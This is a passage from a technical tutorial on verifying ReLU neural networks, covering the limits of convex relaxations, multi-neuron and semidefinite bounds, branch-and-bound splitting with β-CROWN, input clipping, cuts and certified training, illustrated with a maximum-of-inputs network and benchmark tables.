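The maximum of three inputs shows how much loose bounds in one layer can add to the error in the next. Its true maximum is 1, but its upper bound was 1.9 with LP pre-activation bounds and 1.75 with exact ones. Loose pre-activation bounds therefore cause 0.15 of the 0.9 error, and the other 0.75 remains even with exact ones.

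Salman and colleagues' experiments allow a similar comparison on trained networks. For the small convolutional network with ordinary training, solving only the final LP exactly raised the fast dual's proved radius from 0.0150 to 0.0163. Using LPs for the inner bounds as well raised it to 0.0189. Improving the inner bounds helped about twice as much as solving the final LP exactly, though both gains were small compared with the attack radius of 0.053.

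The gap between the LP's proved radius and the attack radius grew with depth in some networks but not all. For adversarially trained digit networks with 100 neurons per layer, the proved radius was typically 33 per cent below the attack radius with two hidden layers and 64 per cent below it with nine. In convolutional networks, doubling the number of convolutional layers increased the gap from 55 to 79 per cent after ordinary training but hardly changed it after adversarial training. Deeper networks also have more neurons, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of depth.

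Case splitting doesn't automatically tighten loose inner bounds. Zhou and colleagues note that existing verifiers usually compute these bounds once at the start and keep them fixed, because updating them for every case would take too long. The verifier then has to split the problem into more cases to make up for the loose bounds.

#### Unstable neurons

The triangle's largest overestimate, −ul/(u − l), grows with the neuron's range. If the pre-activation has midpoint c and can move by w in either direction, the overestimate is (w² − c²)/(2w) once w exceeds |c|. For c = 0.5, this is 0 at w = 0.5, about 0.38 at w = 1 and about 0.94 at w = 2. A larger input region therefore increases the error at neurons that are already unstable and makes other neurons unstable.

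This can happen quickly. For the digit network with ordinary training, increasing the radius from 0.02 to 0.03 raised the share of images that the LP failed to prove robust from 26 to 66 per cent, while the share with known counterexamples rose only from 10 to 20 per cent. Chiu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they averaged margin bounds over 20 images and all nine wrong labels for each. The methods gave similar bounds at small radii, but α-CROWN's fell much faster as the radius grew.

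A user whose proof attempt is inconclusive can test for these causes in turn. If the proof succeeds at a slightly smaller radius, unstable neurons are a likely cause. If solving LPs for the inner bounds improves the result a lot, the errors are building up between layers. If neither helps and attacks still find no counterexample, the relaxation probably needs constraints that link neurons.

### No exact network for the maximum

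Many ReLU networks compute the same function, and a relaxation can give a different bound for each. A different network for the maximum of two numbers might therefore have a tighter triangle bound than 1.5, but Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that no network removes the looseness completely.

They call a relaxation *precise* for a network if it gives the exact minimum and maximum output on every input box. They then ask which functions can be computed by at least one ReLU network for which a given relaxation is precise. They consider only continuous, piecewise linear functions, the kind that ReLU networks compute.

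With a single input, suitable networks exist for many functions:

| Relaxation | Functions of one input with a precise network |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | all monotone functions, but not all convex ones |
| DeepPoly with a fixed lower slope of 0 or 1 | all monotone and all convex functions |
| Triangle | all monotone and all convex functions |
| All neurons in a layer together | all functions |

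The absolute value, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), shows the difference between the first and third rows. For x between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic adds two ranges from 0 to 1 and gives an upper bound of 2. The upper sides of the two triangles are ½ + ½x and ½ − ½x, which add up to 1. Baader and colleagues cite earlier work proving that interval arithmetic is not precise for any ReLU network that computes |x|.

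The triangle also leaves more freedom in designing the network. A convex function with k bends can be written as a straight line plus one ReLU per bend, and each ReLU can open to the left or to the right. The triangle is precise for all 2ᵏ resulting networks. DeepPoly with its lower slope fixed at 0 is precise for only one network of a similar form.

With two inputs, the triangle fails even for the maximum. Baader and colleagues prove this by contradiction. They suppose that some finite ReLU network computes max(x, y) and that the triangle relaxation is precise for it:

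1. The network has finitely many linear pieces, so some point on the diagonal x = y has a small square around it in which no ReLU switches anywhere except on the diagonal. In a small enough square, even interval arithmetic confirms this.
2. Inside the square, every unstable ReLU depends only on x − y. Nested ReLUs of this kind collapse, and the whole network reduces to b + w₁x + w₂y + αReLU(x − y). Each replacement leaves the triangle bounds unchanged or tighter, so they must still be exact.
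3. The function has to equal x below the diagonal and y above it, up to a shift of the square to the origin. This forces the formula to be y + ReLU(x − y), the familiar maximum network.
4. On a square with sides of length s, the triangle's upper bound for that network is too high by s/2. The bounds are therefore not exact, which contradicts the assumption.

The triangle is the tightest relaxation that treats each neuron separately, so the result also applies to every other relaxation of this kind. Yet the exact range of the maximum over a box is easy to compute. The maximum never decreases when an input increases, so evaluating it at the lowest and highest corners of the box gives the two ends of the range.

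The definition has to cover every input box because a network can be designed so that the relaxation gives exact bounds on one fixed box. For inputs between 0 and 1, the network 1 − ReLU(1 − f), where f is the maximum network, cuts off any value above 1, so the triangle relaxation gives exactly [0, 1]. For inputs between 0 and ½, the extra ReLU is stable and has no effect, so the upper bound is 0.75 instead of the true maximum of ½. The design also requires knowing the true maximum in advance, which is what verification is meant to find.

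### The universal convex barrier

Relaxations that treat several neurons in a layer together can bound the maximum network exactly. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes such constraints as a way around the convex barrier and reduces the computation they require by applying them to only a few selected neurons. These constraints do overcome the single-neuron limit, but Mao and colleagues prove that they are subject to another limit.

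Their theorem covers even the tightest possible layer-by-layer relaxation, which takes a convex set of possible inputs to a layer and computes the exact convex hull of the layer's graph over that set, treating all its neurons jointly. This takes far too much computation for most networks.

In their example, both inputs run from −1 to 1, and the network computes

h₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5)  
h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)  
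y = |h₁ − 1| + |h₂ − 1|

where two ReLUs compute each absolute value. The output measures how far the hidden values are from the point (1, 1). The reachable set of the hidden layer is a filled triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two thin spikes that run along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). It doesn't contain (1, 1), and the smallest output on it is 1.

| Input | Hidden values | Output |
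|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | (2, 0) | 2 |
| (−1, 0) | (½, ½) | 1 |
| (−1, 1) | (0, 2) | 2 |
| none | (1, 1) | 0 |

The tips of the two spikes are both reachable, and (1, 1) is halfway between them. Every convex set that contains the reachable set must therefore contain (1, 1), where the output is 0. The true minimum is 1, but the relaxation's lower bound is at most 0, so the relaxation can't prove the true claim that the output is always at least ½.

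Taking a convex hull at the output of a network does not loosen the bound, because the objective there is linear. At a hidden layer it can, because the rest of the network is not linear and can take its smallest value at a point that the hull added. The constraints on later layers can't remove these added points. In a layer-by-layer relaxation, they link only neighbouring layers, and to be sound they have to allow for every value that the earlier constraints allow.

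The error can be as large as desired. For any number T, Mao and colleagues construct a network with a true minimum of T and a relaxed lower bound of at most 0. It needs only one input, x, between −1 and 1:

h₁ = ReLU(x + 1)  
h₂ = ReLU(x)  
y = 2T|h₁ − 1| + 2T|h₂ − ½|

As x increases, the hidden values move from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 1). The output never falls below T along this path, but it is 0 at (1, ½), halfway between its ends. Adding a linear map in front extends the construction to any input polytope with more than one point. Multiplying the output weights by 1000 also multiplies the absolute error by 1000, so a large absolute error may only reflect the choice of units. The authors therefore also prove that the relative error of ReLU networks can be arbitrarily large.

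This is consistent with the result that every piecewise linear function of one input can be computed by some network that joint constraints bound exactly. That result only shows that such a network exists, and the network a verifier is given may be a different one.

A relaxation can also treat several consecutive layers together. If it takes the convex hull of all the layers at once, its bounds are exact. Mao and colleagues prove that no smaller fixed share of the layers guarantees exact bounds. They take a network like the one above and insert layers that copy the hidden values, adding enough of them that no block of jointly treated layers reaches from the first part of the network to the second. If a relaxation can join 90 per cent of the layers and the original network has six, about 55 copying layers are enough. The network computes the same function, but the constraints can no longer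 rule out the false point.

They call the result a *universal convex barrier*. For any fixed relaxation of this kind, any input polytope with more than one point and any error threshold, there is a ReLU network on which the relaxation's error exceeds the threshold. The absolute-error result also holds for sigmoid and tanh networks. Unlike the hardness results for verification, it doesn't depend on whether P equals NP. The authors have formalised all their theorems and proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

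The theorem proves that networks with loose bounds exist, but it doesn't show that trained networks usually have them. Its examples are built so that their smallest output occurs exactly where the hull adds false values, and the network trained against the relaxation in 2019 had a gap of under three points. For a particular network, the relevant evidence is still the range between the bound and the witness.

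"Universal" also does not cover every convex formulation. In *(DNN)^2*, Zhang and colleagues describe a *completely positive programme*, which represents the whole network at once with a linear objective over a convex set of matrices. It has no relaxation gap, but even testing whether a matrix belongs to that set's underlying cone is NP-hard.

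## Tightening a bound that is too loose

For inputs between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation bounds the output of the maximum network, f = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), by 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. A verifier can tighten such a bound by adding convex constraints that exclude some of the points the relaxation allows but the network cannot produce, or by splitting the problem into cases that are easier to bound. Either approach gives the exact bound of 1 for this network. On larger networks, both take much more computation than a single backward pass.

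### Inequalities over a neuron's whole input

The triangle relaxation describes a ReLU using only its pre-activation, a single number. In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) instead relate the output z to all of the neuron's inputs x. They derive the exact convex hull of z = ReLU(w·x + b) when each xᵢ has its own lower and upper limit.

Each input has a high end, the limit that makes the pre-activation larger, and a low end, the opposite limit. For a set I of inputs, let p(I) be the pre-activation with the inputs in I at their low ends and all the others at their high ends. Choose I and one further input h so that p(I) is at least 0 but becomes negative when h also moves to its low end. Then

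z ≤ the sum over i in I of wᵢ(xᵢ − lowᵢ) + p(I)(x_h − low_h)/(high_h − low_h)

These inequalities for all valid choices of I and h, together with z ≥ 0, z ≥ w·x + b and the input limits, describe the hull.

In the maximum network, the ReLU's weights are 1 and −1, so the low ends are x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. The pre-activation is 0 when one input is at its low end and the other is at its high end, and −1 when both are at their low ends. The two valid choices give z ≤ x₁ and z ≤ 1 − x₂. Since f = x₂ + z, adding x₂ to the second inequality gives the exact bound, f ≤ 1.

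A neuron with 10 inputs can have up to 1,260 of these inequalities, and one with 100 inputs about 5 × 10³⁰. A *cutting-plane* method avoids listing them all. It solves the LP with the triangles, finds the inequality that the solution violates most, adds it to the LP and solves again. To find that inequality, it sorts the inputs by how close they are to their low ends and adds them to I in that order. The first input that would make p(I) negative becomes h. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues also give a faster version that runs in time proportional to the number of inputs.

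For the maximum network, the triangle LP's solution is x₁ = x₂ = 1 with z = ½. At this point, x₁ contributes its largest possible value to the ReLU's input and x₂ contributes its smallest, so the method adds the constraint z ≤ 1 − x₂. This forces z to be 0 there, and the next LP returns a bound of 1.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues proved that the triangle's extra error can grow in proportion to the number of inputs. They also built FastC2V, a bound-propagation method that chooses its upper lines from the new inequalities. In their experiments, it verified more images than any method limited to the triangle could, with a modest increase in computation.

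General-purpose LP solvers are still slow on large networks, so De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021) solve the dual problem on a GPU in *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms*. Their Active Set method keeps multipliers for only a few of the inequalities and adds others as it finds violations. Their Saddle Point method needs memory only in proportion to the size of the network. Both methods find tighter bounds than off-the-shelf solvers in about a tenth of the time. De Palma et al. also warn that a verifier must keep the ordinary pre-activation bounds, because without them the new relaxation can be looser than the triangle relaxation.

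The new inequalities still assume that a neuron's inputs vary independently. In the maximum of three inputs, x₃ + ReLU(f − x₃), the second ReLU receives x₂, x₃ and the first ReLU's output. The inequalities allow x₂ and that output to both equal 1, although their sum never exceeds 1. They lower the bound from the triangle relaxation's 1.9 to 1.5, but the true maximum is 1.

### Constraints that link several neurons

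A *multi-neuron relaxation* constrains several neurons in a layer together. In the maximum network, Mao and colleagues link the unstable ReLU to the stable neuron that carries x₂. The joint constraint is again z ≤ 1 − x₂, so the bound is exactly 1. For three inputs, the same argument applies to f and x₃ because the relaxation now includes f ≤ 1. By induction, the bound is exact for the maximum of any number of inputs, each between 0 and 1.

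How much a multi-neuron method tightens a bound depends on which neurons it links. Singh and colleagues published the first such method, k-ReLU, in 2019. It links up to k unstable neurons. Mao and colleagues find that its bound for the maximum network stays at 1.5 for every k, because that network has only one unstable neuron. k-ReLU does tighten the bound for ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), where separate triangles allow outputs from −½ to ½. Linking the two neurons adds the constraint that their outputs are equal, which makes the bound exactly 0.

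Finding these constraints takes a lot of computation because a group of k unstable neurons can have 2ᵏ combinations of active and inactive states, and a layer contains many possible groups. PRIMA, a later method, reduces the computation by approximating the convex hulls of small groups.

*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* reduces it further by linking only two or three neurons in one layer at a time. It uses a score to predict which neurons' looseness affects the output most. For each linear combination of the chosen neurons, the method computes a bound for every pattern of active and inactive states and keeps the loosest, so the constraint holds for all of them. Two neurons need 4 linear combinations, three need 20, and four would need 72.

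The paper adds this method to the verifier Marabou and tests it on 344 robustness queries about fully connected digit classifiers, with a limit of 235 minutes per query. It compares the method with Marabou's usual DeepPoly bounds and with a version that links groups of neurons throughout the network.

| Networks | Queries | DeepPoly | Partial | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise linear activations | 272 | 174 | 245 | 40 |
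| Other activations | 72 | 28 | 56 | 54 |

Most of the improvement over DeepPoly came from one network with eight layers of 100 neurons, where the number of solved queries rose from 33 to 98. The partial method was slower than DeepPoly on many easy queries, because computing the extra constraints took more time than they saved in the search. Linking neurons in all layers usually took too long, but on one network with products and softmax it solved all 36 queries, while the partial method solved 29.

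### Semidefinite relaxations

The *semidefinite relaxation* of a ReLU network, which also constrains products of variables, starts from an exact description of each ReLU:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ and z(z − ẑ) = 0

The equation holds only if z is 0 or ẑ, and the inequalities then require z to be the larger of the two. The equation contains products, so it isn't convex. The relaxation removes this difficulty in three steps:

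1. Collect the variables in a list with a 1 in front, such as v = (1, x₁, x₂, z) for the maximum network, and form the matrix M = vvᵀ of all their pairwise products.
2. Rewrite the constraints in terms of M. The ReLU equation says that the entry for z² equals the entry for zx₁ minus the entry for zx₂, which is linear. The limits 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 become x₁² ≤ x₁, also linear in the entries.
3. Replace the condition M = vvᵀ. Any such matrix has rank one and is *positive semidefinite*, meaning that uᵀMu is never negative for any vector u. Keep the second condition, which is convex, and drop the first.

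The result is a *semidefinite programme* (SDP), which solvers can handle in polynomial time. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang introduced this relaxation for neural networks in 2018.

For the maximum network, the SDP gives an upper bound of ½ + √½, about 1.21. It rules out the triangle's false point because the constraints x₁² ≤ x₁ and x₂² ≤ x₂ fix the products when both inputs are 1, so z must be 0 there. The SDP's highest false point is at x₁ = x₂ ≈ 0.85.

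Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)²*, study a tighter version, the *doubly non-negative relaxation*. It writes the network in terms of non-negative variables, such as z and z − ẑ, and requires every product of two of them to be non-negative. For the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) with x between −1 and 1, the ordinary SDP still allows an output of ½, as the triangles do. The tighter relaxation adds the constraints z₁(z₂ − x) ≥ 0 and z₂(z₁ − x) ≥ 0. Combined with the ReLU equations z₁² = z₁x and z₂² = z₂x, these imply that the matrix entries representing (z₁ − z₂)² add up to at most 0. Positive semidefiniteness then forces z₁ = z₂, so the bound is exactly 0.

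Zhang and colleagues tested the relaxation on small random networks with two inputs. Some had one hidden layer of varying width, and others had several hidden layers of four neurons each. The relaxation was exact in all but two instances, while the ordinary SDP became looser as the networks grew.

The main obstacle is computation. The time a standard SDP solver takes per step grows with the cube of the matrix's size, and in one test the solver ran out of memory on a network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons each. Zhang and colleagues therefore write M as YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns. Their method was slower on the smallest networks, but its running time grew roughly linearly, while the standard solver's grew much faster.

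The smaller problem is no longer convex, so a solver may stop at a local optimum, whose value is not a valid bound. A separate calculation has to certify that the solution is globally optimal. It certified the solutions for 84 to 100 per cent of the networks, depending on their shape, and never certified a wrong answer. At present this calculation is an SDP as large as the original, so the complete method does not scale.

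#### Semidefinite bounds without an SDP solver

SDP-CROWN (Chiu et al., 2025) adds part of this precision to bound propagation, mainly for input regions that limit the Euclidean (ℓ₂) length of a change to the input. α-CROWN chooses lines that are valid on the whole box around a layer's pre-activations, while SDP-CROWN requires them to be valid only where the box overlaps an ellipsoid that also contains the pre-activations, so the lines can be closer to the ReLUs.

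For example, suppose the vector of 100 pre-activations can lie anywhere in a Euclidean ball of radius 1 around zero, and the output is the sum of their ReLUs. The true maximum is 10, reached when every pre-activation is 0.1. Each neuron's own range is −1 to 1, so α-CROWN bounds its ReLU above by ½ẑ + ½. The constants add up to 50 and the sloped parts to at most 5, which gives a bound of 55. Because the ball limits the pre-activations jointly, a total constant of 5 is enough with the same slopes, and the bound becomes exactly 10.

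A layer's weights usually rotate and stretch such a ball. SDP-CROWN encloses the result in an ellipsoid aligned with the coordinate axes, which can be much larger than the stretched ball. Chiu and colleagues keep the stretched shape and also optimise the slopes of the lines. Doing this exactly would require solving a large SDP at every step, so they replace its matrix condition with a stricter one that a GPU can check quickly. This loosens the bound somewhat but keeps it valid.

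The size of the improvement depends on the network. On networks trained to limit how fast their outputs can change, SDP-CROWN was already accurate, and the new version raised the share of images proved robust by only 2 to 11.5 percentage points. On one large digit-recognition network of this kind, SDP-CROWN proved 79.5 per cent of images robust in about 33 seconds per image, and the new version proved 82.5 per cent in about 5 seconds per image. β-CROWN, which splits the problem into cases, proved none within 150 seconds. On ordinary networks, the new version improved more on SDP-CROWN but often took two to three times as long.

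### Splitting the problem into cases

Splitting the maximum network into two cases at the bend in its ReLU removes the error without a new relaxation. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the ReLU outputs x₁ − x₂ and the network outputs x₁. If x₁ ≤ x₂, the ReLU outputs 0 and the network outputs x₂. The largest output is 1 in both cases, so it is 1 overall.

*Branch-and-bound* applies this idea repeatedly. To prove that a margin is always positive, it starts with the whole input region as its only open case and does the following:

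1. Pick an open case and compute a lower bound on the margin.
2. If the bound is positive, close the case.
3. If not, run the network on the input where the relaxed margin is lowest. If the true margin there is zero or negative, this input is a witness, and the property is false.
4. Otherwise, split the case in two and add both parts to the open cases.

The property holds once no open cases remain.

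#### How β-CROWN uses the split

Fixing a neuron as active or inactive makes its equation linear. It also restricts the inputs. In the case x₁ ≥ x₂, the verifier can ignore every input with x₁ < x₂. Ordinary bound propagation uses the linear equation but not the restriction.

β-CROWN adds the restriction through a multiplier. Suppose a case requires ẑ ≥ 0, and L(x) is a linear lower bound on the margin. For any β ≥ 0, L(x) − βẑ is no larger than L(x) on the inputs in this case, so its minimum over the whole input box is also a valid lower bound. For example, if L(x) is ½(x₁ − x₂) in the case x₁ ≥ x₂, its minimum over the whole box is −½. With β = ½, the two terms cancel and the bound becomes 0, the true minimum for this case.

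Gradient ascent optimises the β multipliers together with the α slopes. Each new case starts from the values optimised for its parent case, so a few steps are usually enough. If the restrictions contradict each other, increasing the multipliers can raise the bound without limit, which proves that no input belongs to the case.

#### Splitting inputs or neurons

A verifier can also split the range of an input. Halving each input's range once gives 32 boxes for a network with five inputs, such as the aircraft networks, but 2⁷⁸⁴ for a digit image with 784 pixels. Verifiers therefore usually split neurons instead when a network has many inputs.

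For the maximum network, splitting inputs is less efficient than splitting the neuron, even with only two inputs. On a square with sides of length s in the top corner, the triangle relaxation gives a bound of 1 + s/2. To prove that the output never exceeds 1.01, a verifier can divide the failing square into quarters six times, which leaves 19 squares. Proving that the output never exceeds 1 would take infinitely many squares, but splitting the neuron proves it with two cases.

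The order in which a verifier splits neurons affects how many cases it must check. Simple rules choose the neuron with the widest range, while BaBSR, a common rule, estimates how much each split would improve the bound. Li, Song and Li (2026) argue in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* that these rules overlook where the proof failed. They take the input at which the relaxed network violates the property and look for neurons whose relaxation error contributes to that violation.

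In the paper's example, two neurons have equal influence on the output. Neuron A's pre-activation ranges from −2 to 18, and neuron B's from −4 to 4. At the failing input, A's pre-activation is 8 and B's is 0.

| Neuron | Width of range | True output | Triangle's upper limit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A rule based on width would split A, but splitting B removes twice as much error. Finding the failing input takes almost no extra work because bound propagation has already produced a linear lower bound on the margin. That bound is smallest at the corner of the input box where each coordinate takes the limit that lowers the bound. Li and colleagues report that their rule produces fewer cases and runs faster than established rules on digit and photograph classifiers.

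### Why splitting makes the method complete

Each split fixes the state of one neuron, so after enough splits a case has no unstable neurons left and an LP solves it exactly. There are at most 2ⁿ such cases for n unstable neurons, so the search must end. In practice, most cases need far fewer splits, because any positive bound is enough to verify a case.

Mao and colleagues compare relaxations by how many cases each needs to guarantee exact bounds. With a single-neuron relaxation, the search they consider continues until every neuron in a case is stable. With the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation, the search can stop earlier, once the set of possible values at each layer is a convex polytope, because the convex hull then adds no false values. They prove that this relaxation never needs more cases in the worst case, and for one family of networks it needs exponentially fewer than DeepPoly.

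This result concerns the number of cases, but each case takes far longer to bound with a tighter relaxation. The verifier MN-BaB already combines splitting with multi-neuron constraints, although Mao and colleagues write that all existing methods use single-neuron constraints. In results Zhou and colleagues collected for one image benchmark, MN-BaB verified 19 properties in an average of 137 seconds, and β-CROWN verified 20 in an average of 29 seconds. The two ran on different hardware, so the times are only roughly comparable.

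Mao and colleagues also prove that, for any ReLU network and input polytope, the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation is exact on some equivalent network. They construct this network by clipping the output at its true minimum and maximum, which also works with the triangle relaxation on one fixed region. The advantage of joint constraints is instead that they bound the maximum network exactly on every input box, because the convex hull of a single hidden layer gives exact bounds when the output is linear.

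### Reducing the number of cases

#### Removing inputs that are already safe

A bound that fails to prove the property on a whole case often still proves it on part of that case. Clip-and-Verify, the method of Zhou and colleagues, removes that part before continuing.

Suppose we want to prove that the maximum network's output never exceeds 1.2. The triangle gives f ≤ ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½, which proves the claim wherever x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.4. Any counterexample must therefore have x₁ + x₂ > 1.4, and since neither input exceeds 1, both must be above 0.4. On the smaller square from 0.4 to 1, the triangle's bound falls from 1.5 to 1.3. Repeating the step leaves the square from 0.8 to 1, where the bound is 1.1, which proves the claim without any splitting.

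The example uses *relaxed clipping*, which shrinks the input box. A simple formula gives the box's new limits, and the verifier can reuse its stored linear bounds on the smaller box. For one network, this took 0.3 seconds per case, while recomputing all the bounds took 10 seconds. *Complete clipping* instead uses the linear restriction directly to bound each hidden neuron. With one restriction, the dual problem has a single multiplier, and sorting candidate values gives the exact optimum. With several restrictions, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time. In one comparison, each round took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU, while the commercial solver Gurobi took 2.47 seconds for similar accuracy.

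Zhou and colleagues tested both on networks with few inputs, where the verifier splits the input box. The table compares total running times and numbers of cases.

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft networks | 281 s, 7.2 million cases | 150 s, 2.6 million | 169 s, 1.5 million |
| Stability of controllers | 115 s, 142 million cases | 98 s, 66 million | 84 s, 5.3 million |
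| Networks for computer systems | 1,581 s, 4.4 million cases | 1,166 s, 2.3 million | 2,846 s, 2.1 million |

Complete clipping always needed the fewest cases, but on the last benchmark it nearly doubled the running time. It was more useful on harder problems, such as proving that a neural controller keeps a simulated drone stable over a large set of states. Without clipping, the verifier failed to finish within three days. With relaxed clipping it took about 58 hours, and with complete clipping about 22. On a version with a larger set of states, the verifier finished only with complete clipping, after 29 hours and about 1.5 billion cases.

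#### Cuts from cases already proved

The verifier can also use a case it has already proved to tighten the bounds on the remaining ones. Suppose it has proved the property whenever neuron 1 is active and neuron 2 is inactive. Let s₁ and s₂ be 1 for active and 0 for inactive. Any counterexample must then satisfy s₁ − s₂ ≤ 0, because only the case already proved safe violates this inequality. When a relaxation allows fractional values of s₁ and s₂, adding this inequality as a *cut* tightens the bounds of many other cases. The cut only has to hold for counterexamples, so it may exclude behaviour that the network really has.

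The verifier BICCOS derives cuts this way, while the older GCP-CROWN takes cuts from a mixed-integer solver. On one network for colour photographs, β-CROWN proved robustness on 42 per cent of images, GCP-CROWN on 47.5 per cent and BICCOS on 48 per cent. Attacks showed that no verifier could exceed 53 per cent. The next table shows how many properties each combination of cuts and complete clipping verified on larger image benchmarks.

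| Benchmark | β-CROWN | With cuts (BICCOS) | With clipping | With both | Attack limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 25 | 22 | 27 | 29 |
| cifar10-resnet | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
| cifar100 | 119 | 121 | 126 | 131 | 168 |
| tinyimagenet | 135 | 138 | 140 | 144 | 157 |

Cuts helped most on oval22, and clipping helped more on the two largest benchmarks. Using both gave the best result every time, but it still left 37 properties undecided on cifar100.

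#### Neurons that need no split

An exact mixed-integer encoding usually gives every unstable neuron a binary variable. *SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) shows that some neurons in the last hidden layer don't need one. If a neuron has a positive weight in an output, minimising that output pushes the neuron's value z down to the larger of 0 and its input ẑ, which is the ReLU's true value. When the verifier maximises the output, the same holds for neurons with negative weights.

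The unstable neuron in the maximum network has a positive weight, so the triangle relaxation already gives the exact lower bound. The neuron needs a switch only for the upper bound.

If half the weights are positive, this removes about half the last layer's switches from each problem. With 20 unstable neurons, 10 of each sign, finding both bounds requires checking at most 2¹⁰ + 2¹⁰ = 2,048 combinations instead of about 2.1 million. Xu and colleagues prove that switches in earlier layers cannot be removed in the same way unless P = NP. Their verifier, LayerABS, applies the idea repeatedly, treating each hidden layer in turn as the last one while it computes pre-activation bounds. Tighter bounds make some later neurons stable, so those neurons need no switches.

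On networks trained on digits and small photographs, with 50 to 200 neurons per layer, the new encoding alone reduced running time by up to 34 per cent. LayerABS took up to 67 per cent less time than β-CROWN, and an incomplete version of it took 45 per cent less time than PRIMA while proving more properties. Networks with balanced weights have a lower worst-case limit, but Xu and colleagues have not tested whether these networks are easier to verify in practice.

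### What to try first

An attack should come before any of these methods, because tightening a bound cannot prove a false property. If the attack finds no counterexample, α-CROWN is a sensible next step, since the methods that split cases need its bounds anyway. The choice after that depends mainly on the number of inputs, the size of the network and the shape of the input region.

| Problem | Try next | If the proof still fails |
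|---|---|---|
| About ten inputs or fewer | split inputs, with relaxed clipping | complete clipping and a longer time limit |
| Many inputs, up to about a thousand neurons | split neurons with β-CROWN | a mixed-integer solver with tight pre-activation bounds |
| Many inputs, many thousands of neurons | split neurons with β-CROWN and clipping | cuts |
| ℓ₂ changes to an image | SDP-CROWN | the affine-image version, then splitting |

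The size limits in this table are rough, because the number of unstable neurons matters more than the total. A network with 10,000 neurons, 30 of them unstable, may be easier to verify than one with 500 neurons, all unstable. If splitting makes slow progress on a fully connected network, multi-neuron constraints are worth trying, at first on only a few selected neurons. Full semidefinite relaxations are practical only for very small networks, where a mixed-integer solver can usually find the exact answer anyway.

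If the number of open cases keeps growing, a longer time limit rarely helps, since each additional neuron that needs splitting can double the work. Proving the property on a smaller input region is often more useful, because shrinking the region reduces the number of unstable neurons and the proof is still valid for the inputs it covers.

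## Training networks whose bounds are easy to prove

The methods so far improve the verifier for a fixed network. *Certified training* instead chooses the network's weights to make the property easier to prove. For example, among Salman and colleagues' digit classifiers, the one trained against a relaxation had far tighter bounds than the one trained adversarially.

### The training objective

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a *loss*, a number that is large when the correct label scores poorly. Certified training aims to reduce the largest loss anywhere in the input region:

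minimise over the weights: the average over training examples (x, y) of max { loss(f(x′), y) : x′ within ε of x }

Computing the inner maximum exactly is as hard as verification, so certified training replaces it with an upper bound from a relaxation. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which depends only on the margins mⱼ between the correct label and each wrong label j:

loss = ln(1 + the sum of exp(−mⱼ) over all wrong labels)

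The loss falls when any margin rises, so replacing each margin with a lower bound gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. For example, if two wrong labels have margin bounds of 2 and −0.3, the loss is at most 0.91. If a change in the weights raises the second margin bound to 1, the upper bound on the loss falls to 0.41. Once this upper bound is below ln 2, about 0.69, every margin bound must be positive, so the network is provably robust on that training example.

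Reducing this bound by gradient descent requires its gradient with respect to the weights. An LP solver would be too slow for this, but the dual network's backward pass computes the bound with an explicit formula. Standard training software can differentiate this formula, which consists of matrix products, absolute values and ratios such as u/(u − l). It can also differentiate the pre-activation bounds l and u, because they come from similar formulas.

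In a variant of the maximum network, f = x₂ + v·ReLU(x₁ − x₂), both inputs and the weight v lie between 0 and 1. The largest output is 1 for every such v, but the dual bound is 1 + v/2, so gradient descent on the bound lowers v without changing the true maximum. Lowering v from 1 to ½ reduces the bound from 1.5 to 1.25, but the network no longer computes the larger input, since it outputs ½ instead of 1 at (1, 0). Certified training can similarly tighten the bounds while making the network less accurate.

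In 2018, Wong and Kolter used this method to train a convolutional network for MNIST digits whose test error is at most 5.8 per cent under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.1. A semidefinite method published at about the same time guaranteed an error of at most 35 per cent, and only for fully connected networks with two layers. On such networks, Wong and Kolter's method gave a lower guaranteed error but a higher ordinary error. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports a digit network with a guaranteed error of 6 per cent under changes three times as large, up to 0.3.

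### Why the loosest relaxation often trains best

That digit network was trained with interval arithmetic, known in this literature as *interval bound propagation* (IBP). This is surprising because IBP gives very loose bounds on ordinary networks. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same digit network with several relaxations and compared the results at radius 0.3. They measured each relaxation's tightness by how many images it could prove robust on an ordinarily trained network as the radius grew.

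| Relaxation used in training | Tightness (higher is tighter) | Images proved robust after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| Symbolic intervals | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| IBP for hidden neurons, CROWN for the output | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Fast-Lin; Wong and Kolter with fixed α | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN and DeepPoly | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Symbolic intervals keep each layer's linear equations but enclose every unstable ReLU in a box. Their bounds are always at least as tight as IBP's, so with the best weights for IBP, they would prove robust every image that IBP does. With their own best weights, they would therefore prove at least as many. Their worse result must come from gradient descent failing to find good weights.

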